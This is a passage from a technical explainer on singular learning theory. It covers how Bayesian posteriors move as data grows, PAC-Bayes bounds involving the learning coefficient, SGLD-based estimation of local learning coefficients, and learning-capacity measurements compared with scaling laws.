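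If n = 10,000 and α = ½, the sample grows from 5,000 to 10,000. A regular model with 1,000 parameters moves by 500 × 0.693 = 347 nats. A singular model with the same number of parameters might have λ = 20 and ν = 15, values chosen only for illustration, and would move by 20 × 0.693 − ½ × 5 = 11.4 nats. With ν = 28, which has about the same ratio to λ as in the tanh network, it would move by 17.9 nats. Our uncertainty about ν therefore matters much less than the difference between λ, which is 20, and half the parameter count, which is 500.

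For one additional example, the loss in foresight is L0 + λ/n and the loss in hindsight is L0 + (λ − ν)/n. The difference is ν/n, so λ cancels. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old posterior to the new one, equals the loss of a random draw on the new example minus the loss of the pooled prediction. This is also ν/n on average, by the first two rows of the table of losses.

The balance between the coefficients changes as the sample grows by a larger factor. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 moves the illustrative model by 87 nats, of which λ log(1/α) accounts for 92 and the correction for −5. To infer λ from the movement of the posterior, it is therefore better to compare samples of very different sizes. Adding up small movements does not help, because the KL divergences of the steps do not sum to the divergence between the endpoints. From 5,000 to 10,000 examples, the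 individual steps sum to ν log 2, or 10.4 nats, while the direct comparison gives 11.4.

The formula also predicts that each doubling of a large sample moves the posterior the same distance. In Wu and colleagues' eight-stage experiment, the movements shrank instead, but this does not refute the formula because the distributions in the experiment were not Bayesian posteriors.

### What does this imply for a trained prior?

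A PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate can use the posterior from half the data as its prior. In the linear bound with t = ½, the KL term is twice the KL divergence divided by the number of remaining examples. At n = 10,000, this is about 0.14 for the regular model with 1,000 parameters and 0.005 for the illustrative singular model. With a prior fixed in advance, the regular model would have a KL divergence of roughly (d/2) log n = 4,605 nats, plus a constant, and a KL term of 0.92.

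In a regular model, the oracle prior (the average posterior over all samples) is a normal distribution centred on the true parameters, with twice the variance of a single posterior. The expected KL divergence of a posterior from this prior is again (d/2) log 2, or 347 nats. A prior learned from half the data is therefore as good as one based on perfect knowledge of the distribution. The bound that uses the half-data prior is still twice as loose, because the penalty is spread over 5,000 examples instead of 10,000.

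### When does the formula hold?

The derivation requires full Bayesian posteriors at β = 1, independent examples, and enough data for Watanabe's limits to apply at both αn and n examples, so the fraction α must stay fixed as n grows. At α = 0 the formula gives infinity, while the true KL divergence from the original prior is finite and depends on how probability is distributed under that prior.

The assumptions behind the free energy formula apply here too, except that the prior may fall to zero at the best parameters as long as it does so slowly enough. Watanabe warns that if the true parameter is at the origin, a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) may produce losses that are not proportional to 1/n, because the prior falls to zero there faster than any power of the distance from the origin.

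One of those assumptions, relatively finite variance, also holds for regular models that do not contain the true distribution. Watanabe says it holds for some singular models that do not contain the true distribution and fails for others. A neural network trained on photographs seems likely to be a singular model of this kind. When the assumption fails, the excess loss may not follow λ/n.

### Sudden changes

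The smooth formula describes a posterior that stays in one region of parameter space. Adding data can also move the posterior from one region to another, and the response is then much stronger than the formula would predict from either region's coefficients.

Suppose the parameter space has a simple region with λ = 5 and a complex region with λ = 50, and the lowest loss in the simple region is 0.02 nats per example higher than in the complex region. The local free energy formula then gives the simple region the lower free energy as long as 0.02n is less than 45 log n.

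| Sample size | Extra loss in the simple region (nats) | Complexity penalty it avoids (nats) | Region that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 311 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 200 | 414 | Simple |
| 22,550 | 451 | 451 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 518 | Complex |

The switch comes near n = 22,500. There, each new example changes the log odds between the regions by 0.018 on average, so 244 examples are enough to raise the probability of the complex region from 10% to 90%. The learner's excess loss, measured from the lowest loss of the complex region, then falls from 0.020 to 0.002.

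Between 20,000 and 25,000 examples, the posterior moves by about 57 nats. If ν equals λ in both regions, a posterior that stayed in the simple region would have moved by 1.1 nats, and one that stayed in the complex region by 11.2. Most of the 57 nats comes from the posterior having given the complex region a probability of only about e⁻⁴⁶ at n = 20,000.

These figures leave out constants and noise. A constant difference of 20 nats between the regions would shift the switch by about 1,100 examples. If the complex region contains the true distribution, the difference between the regions' losses on one example typically has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats. Over 22,500 examples, the standard deviation of the total difference is 30 nats, so the switch could easily come 1,700 examples earlier or later in a particular training set. Averaging over many training sets would turn a sharp drop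 in the loss into a gradual one.

Even after averaging, the learning capacity (−n² times the slope of the expected loss) would reach about 2,000 at the switch, although neither region has a coefficient above 50. A high measured capacity may therefore result from the learner moving between solutions, and be little help in judging how complex either solution is.

The limiting theorem does not predict the switch. The simple region determines the learner's predictions for the first 22,000 examples, but it does not affect the global λ because it does not contain the best parameters. The posterior becomes more complex as data accumulate because the simple region's extra loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n.

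Some reorganisation is gradual. Plummer fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to 200 data points and varied β from 0.25 to 2. As β rose, the summed variances of the individual losses fell smoothly, together with the uncertainty about how many points belonged to each component.

### A guarantee for finite samples

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove an upper bound that contains λ and holds with high probability at a finite sample size, where Watanabe's limit theorems give no guarantee. The bound applies to Gibbs posteriors with losses other than the log loss, such as squared error.

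Their main assumption limits the noise when we compare a parameter w with the best parameters. Let R(w) be the excess loss of w, and let Δ be the difference between the two losses on one random example, so that Δ averages R(w). For some constants K and b, every w must satisfy

E exp{s(Δ − R(w))} ≤ exp{s²K·R(w)/2} whenever |s| ≤ 1/(2b).

This implies that the variance of Δ is at most K times its average. The condition is stricter than relatively finite variance because it also limits rare, extreme differences.

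Let ω be the inverse temperature of the Gibbs posterior, which must be below both 2/K and 1/(2b). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss averaged over the posterior is at most

2/[(1 − ωK/2)ωn] × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C],

where m is the multiplicity and C does not depend on n.

The proof uses the PAC-Bayes argument twice, once to bound the population loss by the training loss and once to bound the training loss by the population loss. Combining the two bounds cancels the training loss and its noise, leaving the prior average of e^(−constant × n × excess loss), which gives λ log n as in the free energy formula. Since the term with m can only lower the bound, an upper bound on λ is enough for a valid guarantee.

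In the bound for regression, K = 32B² + 4σ² if the predictions and the true function both lie between −B and B and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². For B = σ = 1, K is 36 and the best choice of ω is 1/36, which makes the factor in front of the bracket 144/n. With λ = 20 and n = 10,000, the λ log n term contributes 2.65 to the bound on the excess squared error, whereas always predicting zero would give an excess squared error of at most 1. The term's contribution falls below 1 only when n reaches about 30,000, and the other terms increase the bound further.

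For comparison, Watanabe's large-sample formula for the same posterior gives about 0.07 at n = 10,000, plus a contribution from ν. One reason for the gap is that Wang and Yang count everything the learner has learned since the prior, a total of λ log n, and average it over n examples, even though most of this learning is over by the last example. A prior trained on half the data would replace λ log n with something close to λ log 2, but Wang and Yang do not prove a bound of that form.

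The assumption is harder to satisfy in classification. For the logistic loss, Wang and Yang assume that each input's true probability of being in the positive class lies between τ and 1 − τ, which gives K = 8/[τ(1 − τ)]. If some labels are 99% certain, K is at least 808 and the factor in front of the bracket is at least about 3,200/n. If some labels are completely certain, this argument gives no bound. Wang and Yang also verify the condition only for predictors close to the best one, while the theorem requires it for every parameter.

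### Matrices and ReLU networks

Wang and Yang first apply the theorem to matrix completion, where the learner fills in a large table from a sample of noisy entries. The table has d₁ rows, d₂ columns and rank r, and the learner represents it as a product of two matrices with an inner width H greater than r. The exact value of λ depends on the shape of the table. When d₁ exceeds d₂ by at least H − r,

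λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2.

A matching formula covers wide matrices, and two more cover matrices closer to square, one for when H + d₁ + d₂ + r is even and one for when it is odd. The printed formula for the odd case has a sign error. For a 6 × 6 matrix of rank 3 with H = 6, it gives λ = 16.75, but the proof gives 17, which is also the value Watanabe uses for his simulation.

Suppose 1,000 people rate 20 kinds of product, the true table has rank 2 and H is 10. The model has 10,200 parameters. Half of that is 5,100, but λ is only 1,090. Since the true rank is 2, two numbers are enough to describe each of the 1,000 rows, and most of the larger factor is redundant.

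When n is 10,000, λ log n is about 10,000, much less than (d/2) log n, which is about 47,000. But the bound also includes the constant C, which Wang and Yang show is at most of order H²(d₁ + d₂) log(rd₁d₂(1 + K)), apart from terms that depend on the true matrix. With K = 36, this expression is about 1.4 million. It leaves out an unknown multiplier, and the true constant may be far smaller than this upper limit. If the multiplier is anywhere near 1, though, the proven bound is weaker than one that used (d/2) log n alone.

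Nagayasu and Watanabe derived an upper bound on λ for ReLU networks. If a small network can produce the true function exactly, λ for a larger network is at most half the number of weights and biases in the small one. Suppose the true function needs a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, which has 61 parameters. Then λ is at most 30.5, even if the learner uses two hidden layers of 1,000 units and has more than a million parameters.

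The result assumes that the small network matches the true function exactly. If it is only a good approximation, λ can be much larger, and the small network corresponds to the simple region in the earlier example, which dominates only up to some sample size. The theorem also requires bounded parameters and outputs, and it applies to random draws from a Gibbs posterior, not to the weights that gradient descent finds.

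Above all, C is unspecified for ReLU networks. It does not depend on n but may depend on the size of the network. Unlike λ, C reflects how small the volume of good parameters was to begin with. Adding surplus units does not change the bound on λ, but Wang and Yang do not show that C also stays the same. With a million surplus parameters, C could exceed λ log n at any realistic sample size.

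## How is the learning coefficient estimated in a trained network?

The standard estimator of the local learning coefficient perturbs a trained network's weights at random, favouring weights with low loss, and measures the average rise in training loss. Multiplying this rise by nβ gives an estimate of λ. The procedure uses no additional data. Lau and colleagues developed it for networks too large for an exact calculation.

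### From free energy to an average loss

The free energy of the region around a minimum w* is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so we could estimate λ by subtracting nL_n(w*) from the free energy and dividing by log n. But the free energy is an integral over all the weights, which is impractical to compute directly for a network with millions of them.

Watanabe published a way around this in 2013. Let F_n(β) be minus the logarithm of the prior average of e^(−nβL_n(w)). It is zero at β = 0 and equals the free energy at β = 1. Its slope at any β is the average of nL_n over the Gibbs posterior at that β. The free energy is therefore the area under the curve of these averages from β = 0 to β = 1. The curve falls as β rises, so its height equals that area at one value of β, and the single average at that value gives the free energy.

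The volume formula gives the right temperature. If the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1), the Gibbs posterior gives that excess loss a probability proportional to t^(λ−1)e^(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The average of nL_n is then about nL_n(w*) + λ/β, which matches the free energy when β = 1/log n. The average at this temperature is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Rearranging it gives the estimator:

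λ̂ = nβ × [average of L_n(w) over the Gibbs posterior − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

With a million examples, β is 0.072, so the effective sample size nβ is about 72,400.

### Why not use ordinary Bayesian inference?

The gamma distribution describes the population loss, but the Gibbs posterior depends on the training loss, including its noise. Its draws therefore fit the training examples slightly better than the calculation assumes. Measured from the optimal weights, nβ times the average rise is about

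λ − βν,

where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, this is d/2 − βd/2. The shortfall of βd/2 arises because the best fit's training loss is d/(2n) below that of the optimal weights.

At β = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference, the estimate would be λ − ν. This is zero for such a model and −2.3 for Watanabe's tanh network. If the tanh network's ν stayed the same at other temperatures, setting β = 1/log n would give an estimate of 4.1 with the experiment's 200 examples and 5.0 with a million. The error shrinks slowly as n grows because it is proportional to 1/log n.

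A smaller β would reduce it further, but nβ must stay large because the volume formula holds only close to the minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states Watanabe's theorem for β = β₀/log n, for any positive constant β₀. The estimate is then correct on average in the limit of large n.

The estimate also has a random error that varies with the training set. Lau and colleagues' expansion of the local WBIC implies that this error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000 examples, this is about 6, or 0.6% of λ.

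### Optimal weights or trained weights?

Nobody knows the optimal weights of a network trained on real data, so researchers measure the rise in loss from the trained weights instead. In a regular model trained to the exact minimum of the training loss, this lower starting point adds back the missing βd/2, so the estimate is d/2 at every temperature.

In a singular model, the two corrections need not cancel. The trained weights may fit noise that the optimal weights would not, which inflates the estimate. With 60,000 examples, the estimate rises by 55 if fitting this noise lowers the training loss by 0.01 nats.

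Lau and colleagues measured the rise in loss in deep linear networks both from the weights that had generated the data and from weights that stochastic gradient descent had reached after 50,000 steps. The estimates from the trained weights were no less accurate. However, the training outputs contained no added noise, so the trained networks had none to fit.

The trained weights may not be at a minimum. If the perturbations reach a region where the loss is 0.01 nats lower, the estimate falls by 724 with a million examples, and it can become negative. Checkpoints from the middle of training are especially prone to this problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), one of several works that adapt the estimator, replaces the loss with regret, the reward that an agent misses by acting suboptimally. It interprets the result as a learning coefficient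 only near a local minimum.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions to those of the perturbed network. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so they are always a minimum. The resulting estimate describes how tightly the network's current behaviour constrains its weights, whether or not that behaviour is a good solution to the task.

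A different remedy is to compare the average of nL_n at two temperatures. This average is about nL_n(w*) + λ/β, so dividing the difference between the two averages by the difference in 1/β gives λ without a reference point. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* uses twelve inverse temperatures, from a tenth of a central value to ten times that value, and fits its estimates using only those within a factor of four of the central value.

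### The algorithm

The theory restricts the weights to a small region around w*. Lau and colleagues replace the hard boundary with a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, so the probability of a set of weights w is proportional to

exp{−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²}.

γ sets the strength of the pull towards w*. For suitable values of γ, this pull is conjectured, without proof, to give the same coefficient as the hard boundary.

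To draw weights from this distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where L_m is the loss on a small random batch of training examples, ∇L_m is its gradient, and ε is the step size. The noise is an independent normal draw for each weight, with variance ε. The gradient lowers the loss, the pull keeps the weights near w*, and the noise spreads them out.

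The estimate excludes the early steps, called burn-in, because the weights have not yet spread as far as the distribution allows. After burn-in, the algorithm averages the batch losses, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies the difference by nβ. Calculating the gradient already produces the batch loss, so each sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

In an invented example, a network with 500 weights has a training loss of 0.200 nats on 10,000 examples, so nβ is 1,086. The losses along a very short chain are 0.200, 0.208, 0.215, 0.222 and 0.225 during burn-in, then 0.228, 0.234, 0.231, 0.225 and 0.232. The last five average 0.230, a rise of 0.030, so the estimate is 1,086 × 0.030 = 32.6, compared with 250 for half the parameter count. Including the burn-in would lower the average to 0.222 and the estimate to 23.9. Because nβ is large, an error of 0.001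 nats in either the training loss or the chain average changes the estimate by 1.1.

### How the sampling goes wrong

A direction in which the loss is ½hx² shows why the step size matters. At each step, the gradient removes a fraction a = εnβh/2 of the displacement x. The direction should contribute ½ to the estimate, but after a long run it contributes ½/(1 − a/2). When a is 0.1 this is 0.53, and when a is 1 it is 1, twice the correct value. When a reaches 2, the displacement grows without limit.

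Small steps cause the opposite error. When a is 0.001, the direction reaches only 18% of its final contribution after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000. A real network has both steep and shallow directions, so a step size small enough for the steep ones can leave the shallow ones far from their final contribution.

Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss is flat, because if it is still rising, even slowly, the estimate may be far too low. To detect steps that are too large, they borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower method that accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. They calculate MALA's acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. Lau and colleagues recommend larger steps in that case, which contradicts their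 explanation that large steps cause the errors.

The strength of the pull, γ, is harder to set. If γ is too small, the chain may drift into a region of lower loss and give a negative estimate. If γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the gradient of the loss, and the samples reflect the prior. When γ is very large, the estimate is nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is an ordinary measure of curvature. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ from 1 to 10, with smaller steps and longer chains if problems persist.

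In some of their runs, though, the pull may have had little effect. For their largest linear networks, γ was 1, ε was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the chain had 50,000 steps. In a completely flat direction, γ = 1 would allow a typical displacement of 1, but reaching it would take tens of millions of steps. Over 50,000 steps, the noise moves a weight by about 0.03, so the samples stayed local more because the chain was short than because of the pull.

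According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, a central open question is what determines the range of these chains. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how quickly the gradient grows, and deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. For example, if the loss is w⁴, the gradient is 4w³, and once w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), each gradient step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further from zero than before. Given enough time, the noise will push the weight that far. Short chains often work anyway, but no theorem explains why.

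### Tests against known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimates, because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. They used 100,000 or a million examples per network, chose one set of sampling parameters for each class, and discarded the first 90% of every chain. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the range, though some chains diverged without producing an estimate. The paper plots the relative errors but doesn't give their average.

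The comparison was also slightly inexact because Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient around randomly generated weights, while Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest value over all optimal weights. The true value at those weights may therefore have been higher than the formula's value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing weights whose local coefficient they could calculate. For example, their method can generate a network with ten layers, a width of 3,000, 90 million weights and a target matrix of rank 1,500. At this network's most degenerate optimal weights, λ is about 4.0 million, while half the parameter count is 45 million. With a million examples, a correct estimate requires the squared error to rise by 55 on average, or 0.018 for each of the 3,000 outputs.

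They compared SGLD with four other samplers, usually on 100 networks per size class. Every sampler gave estimates that were correct on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. Two samplers that adapt the step for each weight did best on larger networks. RMSPropSGLD divides the step by a running average of the gradient's size, and AdamSGLD works similarly. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, gave estimates that varied less, and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly.

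When its steps are too large, RMSPropSGLD fails visibly, with spikes in the loss and estimates far above d/2, the upper bound on λ. Plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same difference for attention heads in a four-layer language model, where only RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training. The true values for those heads are unknown, so this result shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are accurate.

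The errors also depended on how degenerate the optimal weights were. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical optimal weights but too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were systematically too high at typical weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. A sampler can therefore distort a comparison between two solutions even if its average error is small.

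Linear networks cannot test an estimator fully, because their λ always equals half the number of directions that the best weights constrain locally. In other models λ can be lower than that, for example when the loss rises as w⁴ in some direction.

Researchers have had to check estimates for nonlinear networks indirectly. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network, with 100 to 100,000 examples, and the estimates agreed. This suggests that SGLD's random batches and uncorrected steps introduced little error. But both methods sampled the same distribution, so their agreement cannot show that the distribution gives the right λ.

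They also rescaled the weights of ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude without changing the functions the networks compute. This rescaling leaves λ unchanged, and the estimates stayed the same too, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match.

### The largest networks so far

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated learning coefficients for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, apparently the largest models with published estimates. It used the models' compressibility as an independent check. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied SGLD to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, but to measure susceptibilities rather than learning coefficients.

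Sampling at this scale raises doubts about how local the samples are. Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on closing nested brackets correctly. They perturbed one attention head or feedforward block at a time. A perturbation passed if the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions was at most 0.02 nats and the loss and accuracy changed only slightly. All 256 perturbations passed in 99.96% of cases when the random changes were about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, but in only 52% of cases when the changes were 20%.

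Standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far outside the region where the model behaves as it did before sampling. When the chain was pulled back strongly enough to stay inside that region, the samples reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore drew perturbations directly from a narrow normal distribution, discarded those that changed the predictions too much, and weighted the rest by their loss.

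### An exponent, or complexity at one scale?

λ is defined as an exponent in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but the estimator works at a finite temperature, where the loss rises by λ̂/(nβ) on average. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates of about 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. At β = 1/log n, this corresponds to a rise of 0.18 nats, which is not negligible. If the training loss was close to zero, the typical probability of the correct digit fell from almost 1 to about 0.83.

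A model with one weight and an excess loss of 0.01w² + w⁴ shows the effect. Its λ is ½, because the w² term dominates close enough to zero. Without any pull or sampling error, the estimator would give:

| Effective sample size nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

At nβ = 100, the samples spread so widely that the w⁴ term dominates, and the estimate is close to ¼, the value that term would give alone. This estimate correctly describes how the loss behaves at that scale, but it is about half the true exponent.

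The pull has a similar effect. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ),

so the estimate roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ), at half a unit each. If nβ is 10,000, a direction with h = 0.001 contributes 0.45 when γ = 1 but only 0.05 when γ = 100.

Ji and colleagues calculated the curvatures for all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks of Pythia-1B and found no gap between steep and flat directions. If every direction were either steep or completely flat, the estimate would settle at a definite value as nβ rose. Instead, it grew roughly fifteenfold when they raised nβ a hundredfold at a fixed pull. Over that range, the estimate was a count of the directions that matter at a chosen resolution, and it showed no sign of a limiting exponent. This calculation uses only the quadratic part of the loss, but in the region where predictions stayed the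 same, the next correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate at a moderate temperature.

They also asked what standard SGLD measures once it leaves this region. Over training, its estimates had a partial rank correlation of 0.50 with the growth of the loss beyond the quadratic approximation. They had a partial correlation of only −0.02 with the gain Fisher, a curvature measure that closely tracked how much removing a component changed the model's predictions. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they make it hard to interpret an uncalibrated SGLD estimate as a property of the trained solution alone.

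When the true learning coefficients of networks are unknown, Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between similar models, using the same sampling parameters. This removes some of the dependence on scale, but not errors that vary with the geometry. Comparing estimates from different experiments is riskier because the sampling parameters may differ. For a transformer with 3.3 million parameters, they used β = 1/log 100, where 100 was the training batch size, and γ = 100. For their ResNet image classifiers, they used γ = 1.

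## What has been measured by training on more and more data?

The most direct way to measure a model's response to additional data is to train it on samples of increasing size and record how fast the test loss falls. This takes thousands of training runs, but it works for any learner that makes predictions. An early set of experiments found capacities far below the networks' parameter counts, but did not settle whether a network's capacity approaches a constant, as singular learning theory predicts. Larger studies often find that loss follows a power law, which implies that capacity keeps growing.

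### Measuring the slope

In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari measured the learning capacity C, which is −n² times the slope of the expected test loss with respect to the sample size n, for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They trained image classifiers at 14 sample sizes from 200 to 50,000. At each size they drew four sets of examples, divided each set into five parts, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They used five random seeds for each split, which made 100 networks per sample size.

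The slope is hard to measure because the factor n² magnifies every error. Between 40,000 and 50,000 examples, a capacity of 609 lowers the loss by only 0.003 nats. For the network with that capacity, the reported uncertainty in the loss is 0.01 nats. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to the losses at all the sample sizes and differentiated the curve. At the largest samples, they obtained:

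| Network | Data | Weights | Capacity | Capacity as a share of half the weights | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, odd or even | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 1.1% | 0.04 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 3.5% | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 3.9% | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.09% | 5.53 |
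| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.2% | 4.86 |

The errors for the two MNIST networks are almost as large as the estimates, but they are much too small to explain the gap between capacity and parameter count. The top of the range for the fully connected network is 1,169, while a regular model of the same size would have a capacity of half the number of weights, or 39,451.

The shape of the capacity curve is less certain. The fitted formula is a sigmoid,

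C(n) = K / (1 + B·n^(−c)),

which starts near zero, rises once and levels off at K. Chen and colleagues report that capacity saturates at both small and large sample sizes, except that AllCNN and the LSTM were still rising at their largest samples. But the formula assumes that every curve levels off eventually. While B·n^(−c) is large, the sigmoid is almost a power law, so the data determine K only if the curve has begun to flatten. A seventh-degree polynomial gave similar estimates, but the researchers constrained it so that capacity could only rise. Neither fit could have shown the peak in capacity that we would expect when a learner switches from a simple solution to a complex one.

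The sampling may have introduced another error. The researchers describe their data sets as bootstrapped, which normally means that a set can contain the same example more than once. If so, some test images also appeared among the training images. With 50,000 draws from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 55% of the test images would be duplicated in this way, compared with 0.3% for 200 draws. The measured loss would then fall too quickly as n grew, and the measured capacity would be too high.

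Chen and colleagues identify the capacity at large n with the learning coefficient λ, because the excess loss of a Bayesian learner approaches λ/n. This holds for predictions averaged over the posterior, but the experiment averaged the losses of individual networks. For individual draws from a posterior, the excess loss is (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. Networks trained by gradient descent are not posterior draws, so the measured capacity need not equal λ or λ + ν.

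The researchers also sampled weights with a Langevin chain while adding examples to the training set. The capacities were much larger, which they take as a sign that capacity can be used to distinguish between training algorithms. But the chain's formula replaces the log loss with one minus the probability of the correct label. The two are close only when that probability is near 1, so part of the difference may come from this substitution.

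### Does a smaller capacity mean better predictions?

Chen and colleagues propose choosing the model with the smallest capacity. To test this, they ranked models by capacity and by test loss at the same sample size and computed Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It averaged 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2, which means that about 70%, 61% and 48% of pairs were in the same order.

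The values in the table count more strongly against the proposal. On CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2, the network with the larger capacity has the lower loss. The difference in capacity on CIFAR-10 is within the errors, but on WikiText-2 the LSTM's capacity is clearly larger than the recurrent network's. If two models have the same lowest achievable loss L0 and their excess losses are C/n, the one with the smaller capacity must predict better. But if their L0 differs, a high capacity may mean that one model is still learning something the other can't learn.

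The evidence on double descent has a similar weakness. With 50,000 MNIST examples, the test loss of fully connected networks showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew from 10 to 100. The researchers also plotted test loss against capacity and fitted a straight line at each of six sample sizes. The loss rose with capacity at the five smaller sizes, but at 50,000, where they had shown double descent, the slope was not significantly different from zero. A straight line also cannot reveal a second descent. The plots suggest that capacity orders these networks better than weight count does, but they don't show that capacity explains double descent.

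The experiment with artificial data is more convincing. The researchers generated inputs whose variance was concentrated in fewer and fewer directions, and labelled them with a fixed random network. The same student architecture had a capacity of 1,117 ± 221 on the most spread-out inputs and 70 ± 19 on the most concentrated, so the difference must come from the data.

The method also works for learners without a fixed set of weights, such as random forests, which a sampler that perturbs weights could not have measured. Random forests average the votes of many decision trees, and their capacities were about a thousand times smaller than their number of leaves. Unlike most of the neural networks, the forests showed no levelling off at large sample sizes.

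### The claimed link to PAC-Bayes

Chen and colleagues argue that learning capacity is nearly the same as an effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory. They begin with the inequality

population loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + KL(Q‖P)/n.

They call this a loose version of the usual bound, which has a square root around the last term. But removing the square root makes the bound tighter whenever KL/n is below 1, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. The simplified inequality is not a valid guarantee. If Q equals the prior P, for example, the KL is zero, and the inequality would imply that the population loss can never exceed the training loss.

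The right-hand side is smallest when Q is the Bayesian posterior, and its minimum is the free energy divided by n. The next step approximates the loss by a quadratic, which is unreliable for singular models. This gives (d/2) log n, plus terms that depend on the Hessian's eigenvalues and the width of the prior, all divided by n. The following line omits the factor log n without explanation, though it is 10.8 at n = 50,000. This factor matters because the free energy divided by n averages the excess loss over every example since the first, while the capacity concerns only the next one.

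The last step is to choose the prior's width from the Hessian's eigenvalues so that the remaining terms match the capacity. Those eigenvalues come from a trained network, but a PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The researchers suggest estimating the eigenvalues from held-out data, which would fix this problem but not the missing logarithm.

The effective dimension, which is the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that shrinks as n grows, was of the same order of magnitude as the capacity for both MNIST networks. The rank correlation between effective dimension and capacity was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2 for LeNet, which is consistent with no relation (p = 0.37). Since both quantities tend to rise with n, even the 0.99 correlation is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

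### Power laws and a constant λ

Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a network's loss falls as its size, its training data or the computation used to train it grows. They often take the form of power laws. If the excess loss is A·n^(−a), differentiating it and multiplying by −n² gives

C = aA·n^(1−a).

The capacity is constant only if a = 1, which is the λ/n law. If a = 0.3, ten times as much data multiplies the capacity by 10^0.7, or about 5. With A = 2, for example:

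| Examples | Excess loss (nats) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 379 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 1,897 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 9,509 |

Treating the capacity as constant would always make forecasts of the possible improvement too low by a factor of 1/a. Someone who measured a capacity of 379 at 10,000 examples would conclude that unlimited further data could lower the loss by only 379/10,000, or 0.038 nats. Under the power law, the possible improvement is 0.126 nats.

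A power law is compatible with Watanabe's theorem, which describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity. Since λ cannot exceed d/2, the excess loss of any fixed network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions must eventually fall as 1/n. In the example, the capacity of a network with a million parameters would reach d/2, or 500,000, only at about 290 million examples, so the power law could hold for most of the dataset sizes used to train such a network. Many scaling studies also enlarge the network as the data grow, so the capacity has no single λ to approach.

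*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) argues that the error of finite-dimensional models naturally falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of ½ or 1 depending on the loss. It conjectures that explaining other exponents requires data of unbounded complexity, which no finite number of parameters can capture. In its toy model, data whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, produce power laws with a range of exponents.

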